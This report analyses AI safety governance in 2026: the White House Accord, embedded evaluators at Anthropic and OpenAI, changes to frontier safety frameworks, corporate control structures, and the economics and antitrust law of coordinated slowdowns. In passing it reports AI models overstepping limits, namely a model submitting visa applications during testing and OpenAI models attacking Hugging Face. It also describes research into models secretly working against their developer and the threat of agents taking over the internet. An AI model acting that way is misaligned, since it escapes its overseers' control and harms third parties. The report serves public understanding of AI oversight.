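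The Accord had no deadlines at first. On October 4 Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On December 3 the group met the six companies and agreed on dates, which are listed in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

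| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

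Hiring an auditor is much easier than passing an audit, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Companies can also hire them a month before setting the minimum standards. Each company writes its own standards, so an auditor could confirm that a company meets them even if they are too low. The promise about the board is even weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying only that the companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

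### What have the six companies done since signing?

Anthropic has given outsiders the most access, judging by the companies' announcements. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic said on October 15, 2026 that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic designs its models.

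METR will publish its conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them. The company can require narrow cuts, for example to protect trade secrets, but METR may publicly object to a cut. These terms may be the result of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

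OpenAI announced its programme on November 16. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company would notice. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will search for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

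OpenAI presented these assessments as support for its commitments under the Accord. On September 12 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

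Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI and publish two reports, with limits on what they can include. Apollo can publish what an employee said only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI has plausibly met the Accord but not Altman's promise. That seems right. OpenAI could meet one and not the other only because the Accord calls for much less than Altman offered.

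Both companies choose their own evaluators. METR also works for both, so a small number of evaluators may end up judging much of the industry. Anthropic is trying to expand the field. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it too has an interest in public confidence in the technology.

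Google and Meta do not appear to have named an outside auditor under the Accord by early December. Like Nvidia and xAI, they still had until the end of the month to hire one.

Outside evaluators do not guarantee that a company's controls work. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government's task force took its first action in October because an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications while being tested. The Accord's first layer is supposed to stop models from using outside systems in unintended ways. It would be unfair to call the incident a breach without knowing whether it happened before or after Anthropic signed, but an auditor should investigate this kind of failure.

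### Did the pledges spread good practice?

Defenders argue that these pledges spread testing and common safety practices years before any law required them. Laws take time to pass, and officials in 2023 knew much less about frontier models than the companies did. In the meantime, the pledges gave slower companies a standard to meet.

The Seoul commitments provide the best evidence for this. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published frameworks in 2023, so the pledge did not prompt those. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, and xAI released a draft. The timing strongly suggests that the deadline made a difference. A pledge that sets a date and calls for a public document seems able to make companies write a policy they might otherwise have written later or not at all.

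It is less clear that the pledges made those policies strict. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The coming laws probably explain some of the extra detail. Meanwhile, the promise to pause, which would have cost companies the most, became weaker.

Outside testing also spread, though early tests were limited. METR, which ran some of the first evaluations of frontier models, says in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it never meant to claim it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. A company could therefore get credit for external testing under the 2023 commitments even if no outsider had thoroughly checked its safeguards.

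METR's new position inside Anthropic is a big advance on that, but the Accord didn't cause it. Anthropic had already announced its plan for embedded evaluators and its partnership with Accenture before the signing, and Altman had made his promise. According to NPR, Altman's promise followed public alarm over the Hugging Face attack. The attack and a competitor's example seem to have achieved more than the negotiated pledge. The Accord may still help if it makes the two companies less likely to abandon these programmes once public attention fades.

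Another defence is that detailed technical rules would soon become outdated, whereas an independent assessor can adapt as models change. National Law Review makes a version of this point. It is a good argument for audits, but it doesn't show that audits should be voluntary, since a law could require every developer to hire a qualified assessor and publish the results without dictating which tests to run.

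The Accord may also have helped delay a law. Trump said that the companies "have to self-police" and did not need further regulation, while Crowell & Moring saw mounting calls for it. But he had resisted new rules before the Accord, so it may have given him an argument for a decision he had already made. The Accord itself says that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

The deadlines in December and January will be a better test of the Accord than anything Anthropic or OpenAI has done so far, because some of the other signatories have more to change. In July the Future of Life Institute reported that it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and it recommended independent audits at Google DeepMind and a way to audit Meta's framework. If those companies create working teams and give auditors real access, they will have done something they weren't already doing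 when they signed.

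## Can an AI company hold to its own limits when they become costly?

Under the White House Accord, each company writes its own safety standards. The leading developers had already done this in their frontier safety frameworks, and some of those limits have since become expensive to keep.

### How a framework works

A framework starts from a capability threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous without better protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological weapon. A model with that ability needs safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests and stronger security for the model weights. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company should hold the model back.

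Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

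The company decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), staff experts write the risk assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy, then decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. The people who would have to explain a delay to investors therefore also judge whether one is necessary.

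AI companies have plenty of room for judgment in applying their own limits, because the tests are often inconclusive. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it explained that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models arrive before such trials finish.

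Anthropic has also admitted some small breaches of its own policy. Anthropic (2026) reports that in the policy's first year it finished one set of tests three days late and ran others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

### What Anthropic removed in 2026

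Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic had revised it four times by July. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards, unless rivals lacked them too | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
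| Security against theft by governments | A commitment for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Threshold: could replace an entry-level remote researcher | Threshold: could replace all research staff, or AI doubles the pace of progress |
| Safety goals | Required safeguards | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, which also cover some unreleased models |
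| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Required if a highly capable model's report has major redactions, or if Anthropic's trust asks |

Anthropic did not lower the safeguards it already had. The old promise also had what Williams and Freund call an escape clause. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. Starting with the second version, in 2024, it could do so if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.

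Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards for future models unless its rivals were lax, but since the rewrite it has promised weaker ones unless its rivals are strict or it has a clear lead.

Anthropic must now delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor is close to having one. It must then wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then match their overall level of safety before going ahead.

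Neither rule binds Anthropic when several companies are closely matched and one competitor is careless, which is probably the most likely situation. The current policy adds that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but that leaves the choice to the company.

A conditional promise can still be useful if each company can see what the other is doing, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether the conditions hold.

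### Was Anthropic right to drop the promise?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development was that it can't make the world safe alone. It argued that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, made the same argument to Time. Anthropic also blamed slow government action and the difficulty of the safeguards. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

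The claim that a lone pause could make the world less safe depends on what Anthropic would do with its lead. In Gan's model, one lab slowing down alone still reduces the chance of catastrophe. Anthropic's conclusion could be right if its safety research or its influence on others outweighs the danger Anthropic adds, but Anthropic has a stake in that judgment.

A better argument for the change is that if crossing a threshold would stop a company's work, its leaders have a strong reason to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic was unlikely ever to have paused. They think it would probably have used the escape clause and then had a reason to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was untrue. They were initially negative about the rewrite, but came to prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow.

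Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy, defends the rewrite in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily have got a different impression. He isn't neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president, as he disclosed in an earlier essay, *We're Not Ready*.

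Critics reply that Anthropic's own staff had encouraged that impression. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation, employees had described the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and argues that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

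The critics are right about the promise, because a footnote allowing an exception doesn't excuse a company for letting people believe there isn't one. Williams and Freund also point out that, by Anthropic's own reasoning, only a common rule can solve the problem, so the company should campaign for one much harder than it had by early 2026. They add that it could have made less demanding promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

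Anthropic has done some work toward its new goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that on October 6 the company completed a system for finding ways around its own biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. The goal required the system to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders whom Anthropic rewards for finding such flaws. But the company set this goal and judged its own success, and goals of this kind cost money without delaying a product.

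### The threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research has been the hardest test of the policy. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet replace an entry-level researcher, but acknowledged that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

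In its risk report that month, Anthropic argued that the chance of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The old policy had no routine for publishing outside disagreement like this, so the change increased openness.

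Since July, either of two developments has been enough to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

Anthropic's example of doubling the pace starts with a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power and use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

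In August Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. In the example, that would be about a 76-fold gain in a year. METR thought Anthropic could plausibly have crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

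Anthropic announced on November 10, in a filing for its public share offering, that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. METR has said that Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing some of the forecasts, so outsiders can't properly check the decision.

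Meeting the threshold did not require a pause. The policy calls for ambitious security research, thorough tests of the models' behaviour, and records of all critical development work, which AI then searches for signs of trouble. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, even for a much less capable research model. Publishing such a case is now only a recommendation to the industry.

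The decision supports the argument that strict consequences discourage honesty. Anthropic was willing to declare the threshold crossed on the basis of a forecast once crossing it no longer threatened its business. Securities law may also have encouraged candour, because investors can sue if a prospectus omits a material risk. But the candour did little harm to the company, which sold shares to the public nine days later.

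### Exceptions for a rival's risky model

Other developers' frameworks also account for the possibility that rivals will be less careful. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it announced that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

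OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards are stricter than Anthropic's old exception, which a competitor could trigger before releasing anything, but they still allow a large drop. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rated 8 out of 10 and a careless competitor's rated 2. OpenAI could fall to 3 and remain the more protective of the two. A third company with a similar exception could then cite OpenAI's weaker safeguards to justify lowering its own.

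Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was vaguer. The company's use of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", and it had no duty to announce a change. In its first framework, from the same month, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if it couldn't reduce the risk. That promise would no longer apply once a competitor had released a model that could do the same thing, because Meta's model would not be unique.

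Companies can defend these exceptions by arguing that withholding a capability does little good if everyone can get it elsewhere. That makes sense for a recipe, since a second copy adds little danger, but less so for the risk of losing control of a model, because every additional badly controlled system adds to that risk.

### Has a framework ever held a model back?

The clearest case is from May 2025, when Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to a new model as a precaution. Anthropic says the policy made it build filters that check requests and answers for content related to chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without proof that it was. The frameworks changed how the companies released these products but didn't keep them off the market.

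Anthropic also changed its rules in the month it had to meet them. Version 2.2, from May 14, 2025, excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The company argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, not from the few employees who might steal one. The argument is reasonable, but a safety limit provides less assurance if a company can narrow it when the deadline comes.

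Claude Mythos Preview is a better-known example of restraint. In April 2026 Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, because it was so good at finding software flaws that attackers could have used it to do great damage. The organisations could use it to repair their own systems first. Anthropic's leaders chose this limit even though the Responsible Scaling Policy, which had no threshold for cyberattacks, did not require it.

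Commercial motives could partly explain why Anthropic limited the release of Mythos. A limited release saves scarce computing power, builds ties with large customers and advertises the model's abilities. A serious attack using Mythos would have hurt Anthropic as well as the victims. But a limited release gives up sales, so the case is decent evidence that a developer will forgo some revenue to prevent a visible, near-term harm. It is weaker evidence that a developer would do the same for dangers that would appear later or be harder to trace.

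Anthropic's motives are even harder to separate in the case of Model 2, a system it described in its August *Risk Report* (2026) but had not released. On a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, compared with 54.8 percent for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that the company may have specialised it for internal work, thought it too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would speed up other developers. A company that keeps its best research model to itself loses revenue but may gain ground on its rivals. Withholding the model also doesn't avoid the danger of automated research, which comes mostly from using such a model inside the company.

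### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

Since a company can rewrite its own policy, some founders have tried to give control to people who don't profit from the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. It set up a business in 2019 to raise money, but the nonprofit's board kept control of the business.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to lose money, because they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

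Altman's dismissal from OpenAI shows that a board's legal control of a company may not be enough. The directors could dismiss him, but they couldn't keep the company running if its staff left for an investor with the money and computers to carry on the same work. People often cite the episode as a case of profit defeating safety, which goes too far because the board never publicly identified a dangerous decision it was trying to stop.

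In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's control of the business, but it abandoned the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it completed a different restructuring, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release. But almost the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation was poorly placed to act as an independent check.

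### Anthropic's trust and the stock market

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce such a company's duty to balance profit with other interests, so people who might suffer from its mistakes cannot. Its more unusual safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but the directors it elects could.

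The trust gained more power in April 2026. It can now demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its competitors are dangerous anyway, the trust and the board must both approve the report. But Anthropic only consults the trust on changes to the policy itself, and this structure did not stop the company from removing the promise to pause.

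Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption from stock exchange rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that handles board nominations. The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are the head of the drug company Novartis and a former Trump White House official. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust can't restrain the founders when employees side with them against it, as happened to OpenAI's board.

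Anthropic sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it raised more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, the largest offering ever. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, so they can't force the company to hurry. Anthropic also warned them that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that the company's public benefit status might deter some investors.

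Spending commitments, shareholdings and competition can also put financial pressure on a company. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. A company with that commitment needs fast-growing sales, and during a long pause it would be paying for computers it couldn't fully use. Founders and employees also hold much of their wealth in shares. Each founder has more than 240 million shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, self-improving AI is central to Anthropic's business, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it.

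Other developers have weaker structures for holding them to their limits, or none. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose founders control most of its votes, and Mark Zuckerberg has the same power at Meta. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI. These controlling shareholders could order a costly pause without asking other shareholders, but nobody outside their companies could force them to.

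### Can employees enforce the limits?

Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous way to report breaches. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. In July, however, it limited access to the unredacted risk reports, previously open to all regular staff, to a group of at least 200. It said it needed to protect sensitive information as the company grew. Other staff receive a version with minimal redactions.

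The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. On the day of Anthropic's share offering, he joined protesters outside its office and called for a ban on AI that improves itself. "At this point, the companies are the problem," he said, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*.

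The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported in September that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he considered current models low-risk. He and Coxon seem to disagree less about the risk than about whether working at Anthropic reduces it.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, but Robinson had been unusually well placed to compare the company's public reports with its private discussions.

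On October 8 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people left, developers would lose skills they need and the credibility that respected safety researchers provide. But if only the most worried people leave, the company loses the employees most likely to object to a bad decision. Amodei argues for taking part because the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that developers decide how carefully to train a model and whether to hold it back.

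Both arguments assume that staff can change what the company does. The best evidence that they can is the 2023 revolt at OpenAI, when employees used the threat of leaving to restore their chief executive. No comparable share of a frontier developer's staff has threatened to leave unless it delayed a model. Employees whose shares have just become easy to sell can afford to resign, but those who stay have more to lose if a delay lowers the share price.

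The day before Anthropic's offering, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". By November 24, more than 1,000 people had signed, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the statement's organisers also cited the removal of the pause pledge. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that a METR analysis that month found Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which supports part of the accusation.

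Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to METR that many of its conclusions matched his own. He defended the company's heavy redactions, arguing that revealing what drove the speedup would help others go faster. He also promised new safety and security measures. Anthropic had already acknowledged in its prospectus that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe.

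The statement singles out Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, a competitor that ranked far below Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's index. Anthropic ranked first in that index, but this doesn't refute the statement, because the most careful company in a dangerous race can still be unsafe.

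## Can competing developers agree to slow down together?

A developer that won't slow down alone may be willing to slow down if its rivals do. Judging by the formal race models, a common limit would reduce the danger far more than one company's restraint. But any company that joins can earn more by secretly breaking the agreement, so the others need to be able to detect cheating and make it unprofitable.

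### Why an agreement needs detection and a response

Suppose two companies each earn 10 a period if both slow down and 6 if both race. A company that secretly races while its rival slows down earns 16 a period until the rival notices, and both race in every period after that. Compared with keeping the agreement, cheating earns the company 6 more in each period before discovery and 4 less in each period afterwards.

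Whether that is worth it depends on how much the company values later profits. Let d be the value it puts on a dollar of next period's profit, compared with a dollar now. If the rival needs k periods to catch it, pacing pays at least as well as cheating when

dᵏ ≥ 0.6

| Periods before the rival catches the cheat | Lowest value of d at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.88 |

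At d = 0.7, keeping to the agreed pace forever is worth about 33. Cheating is worth 30 if the rival detects it after one period and 37 if detection takes two, so one extra period of delay gives a developer reason to break the agreement.

Detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. If the honest company kept pacing after it discovered the cheating, the cheat would go on earning 16. The threat to race is believable as long as a company that paces alone earns less than 6, because racing is then its best reply. But racing also brings back the danger the agreement was meant to reduce. A government fine of more than 6 for each period of cheating would deter cheating without restarting the race.

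A company may value later profits little because it expects the contest to end soon. If it thinks there is a 50 percent chance each period that no profits will remain, its discount factor d cannot exceed 0.5, and pacing fails even if cheating is detected after one period. Companies that expect AI to soon take over AI research may think this way, which is a reason to reach an agreement early.

### What did the chief executives propose?

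On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about that summer, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

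His plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company. Anthropic promised to accept such evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Dario Amodei's rivals quickly expressed support, but they didn't all support the same thing. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and reshared an interview in which he had suggested that competitors examine each other's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked Amodei's essay to his own plan for an industry standards body, according to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026). Three days later, Altman and Nvidia chief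 executive Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely without regulation, according to *Trump advisers meet Anthropic executive over AI safety* (The Straits Times).

Researchers had raised the subject first. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Some had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

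In October more than 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. The letter focuses on containing models that can carry out cyberattacks, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekânın Öncülerinden Uyarı*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) reports that he thought the recent incidents pointed mainly to engineering mistakes.

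| Proposal | What it would commit a company to do |
|---|---|
| Amodei, first step | Give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access |
| Amodei, second step | Follow shared safety standards and limits on the rate of progress |
| Altman | Give evaluators the same kind of access; no specific speed limit |
| Musk | Let competitors examine a model before its release |
| Hassabis | Submit models to a standards body for testing |
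| Employees' statement, July | Nothing; the request is to the US government |
| Scientists' letter, October | Isolate models capable of cyberattacks and report containment failures to an international body |

Only Amodei's second step would directly limit how fast a company develops AI. The other proposals could delay a release if a test went badly, but a company could still develop its internal models as fast as it liked.

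On November 30, in the second part of the essay, Amodei proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself. It has also delayed the start of training for its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights.

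That delay is better evidence of restraint than any of September's endorsements, because training time is valuable and no law required the company to give it up. Its value as evidence depends on whether Anthropic would otherwise have been ready in November, which the evaluators inside the company may be able to check. The 14-day trial is much weaker evidence, because it is less than a quarter as long as the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose.

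### What would the companies measure?

An agreement on speed needs a measure that rivals can check. In November, OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested it as a possible guide to pacing, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #197*. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the proposal to Pachocki. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. The score falls as models get better at prediction, so companies could agree to limit how fast it falls.

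Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a base model has been through only the first stage of training. Much of a model's skill at research or hacking comes from later training, which a limit on base models would miss. A company could also lower the score by training on the test text, unless an outsider kept that text secret. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers the idea of pacing to a pause.

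A waiting period between training a model and using it for research avoids part of this problem. An evaluator with access to a company's computers could see when training finished and when staff first used the model, without having to judge how capable it was. The companies would still need to agree on which models are capable enough for the wait to apply.

They would also have to trust the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, the nonprofit now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic. This connection doesn't show that METR is biased, but if METR accused OpenAI of cheating, OpenAI could cite it to dispute the finding, which would make the finding a weaker basis for a response.

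### When is a slowdown illegal?

The game above is also the standard economic model of a cartel. The payoffs work the same way if the companies agree to keep prices high instead of pacing development. They don't show whether the companies earn more because they have avoided a catastrophe or because their customers get less for their money.

US antitrust law could make it illegal for competing developers to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat plain agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output as illegal regardless of any benefits. If several developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court could see that as an agreement to limit output. Each developer could lawfully wait six months if it decided to do so alone.

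Developers who agreed to a delay might not be able to defend it in court by arguing that it made people safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court ruled that a defence cannot rest on the idea that competition itself is unreasonable.

Companies can also use an agreement to delay safety measures. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls under cover of a joint research programme. The carmakers settled and accepted a ban on such agreements. If AI developers could agree in private on how fast to develop AI, they could also agree to hold back expensive safeguards.

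Courts treat safety standards more leniently, usually weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. If a standard requires a model to pass a test for biological weapons risks before release, companies can still compete to pass it first. But the process for setting standards has to be fair. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a steel conduit maker that had helped pack a safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep competing plastic conduit out of the electrical code.

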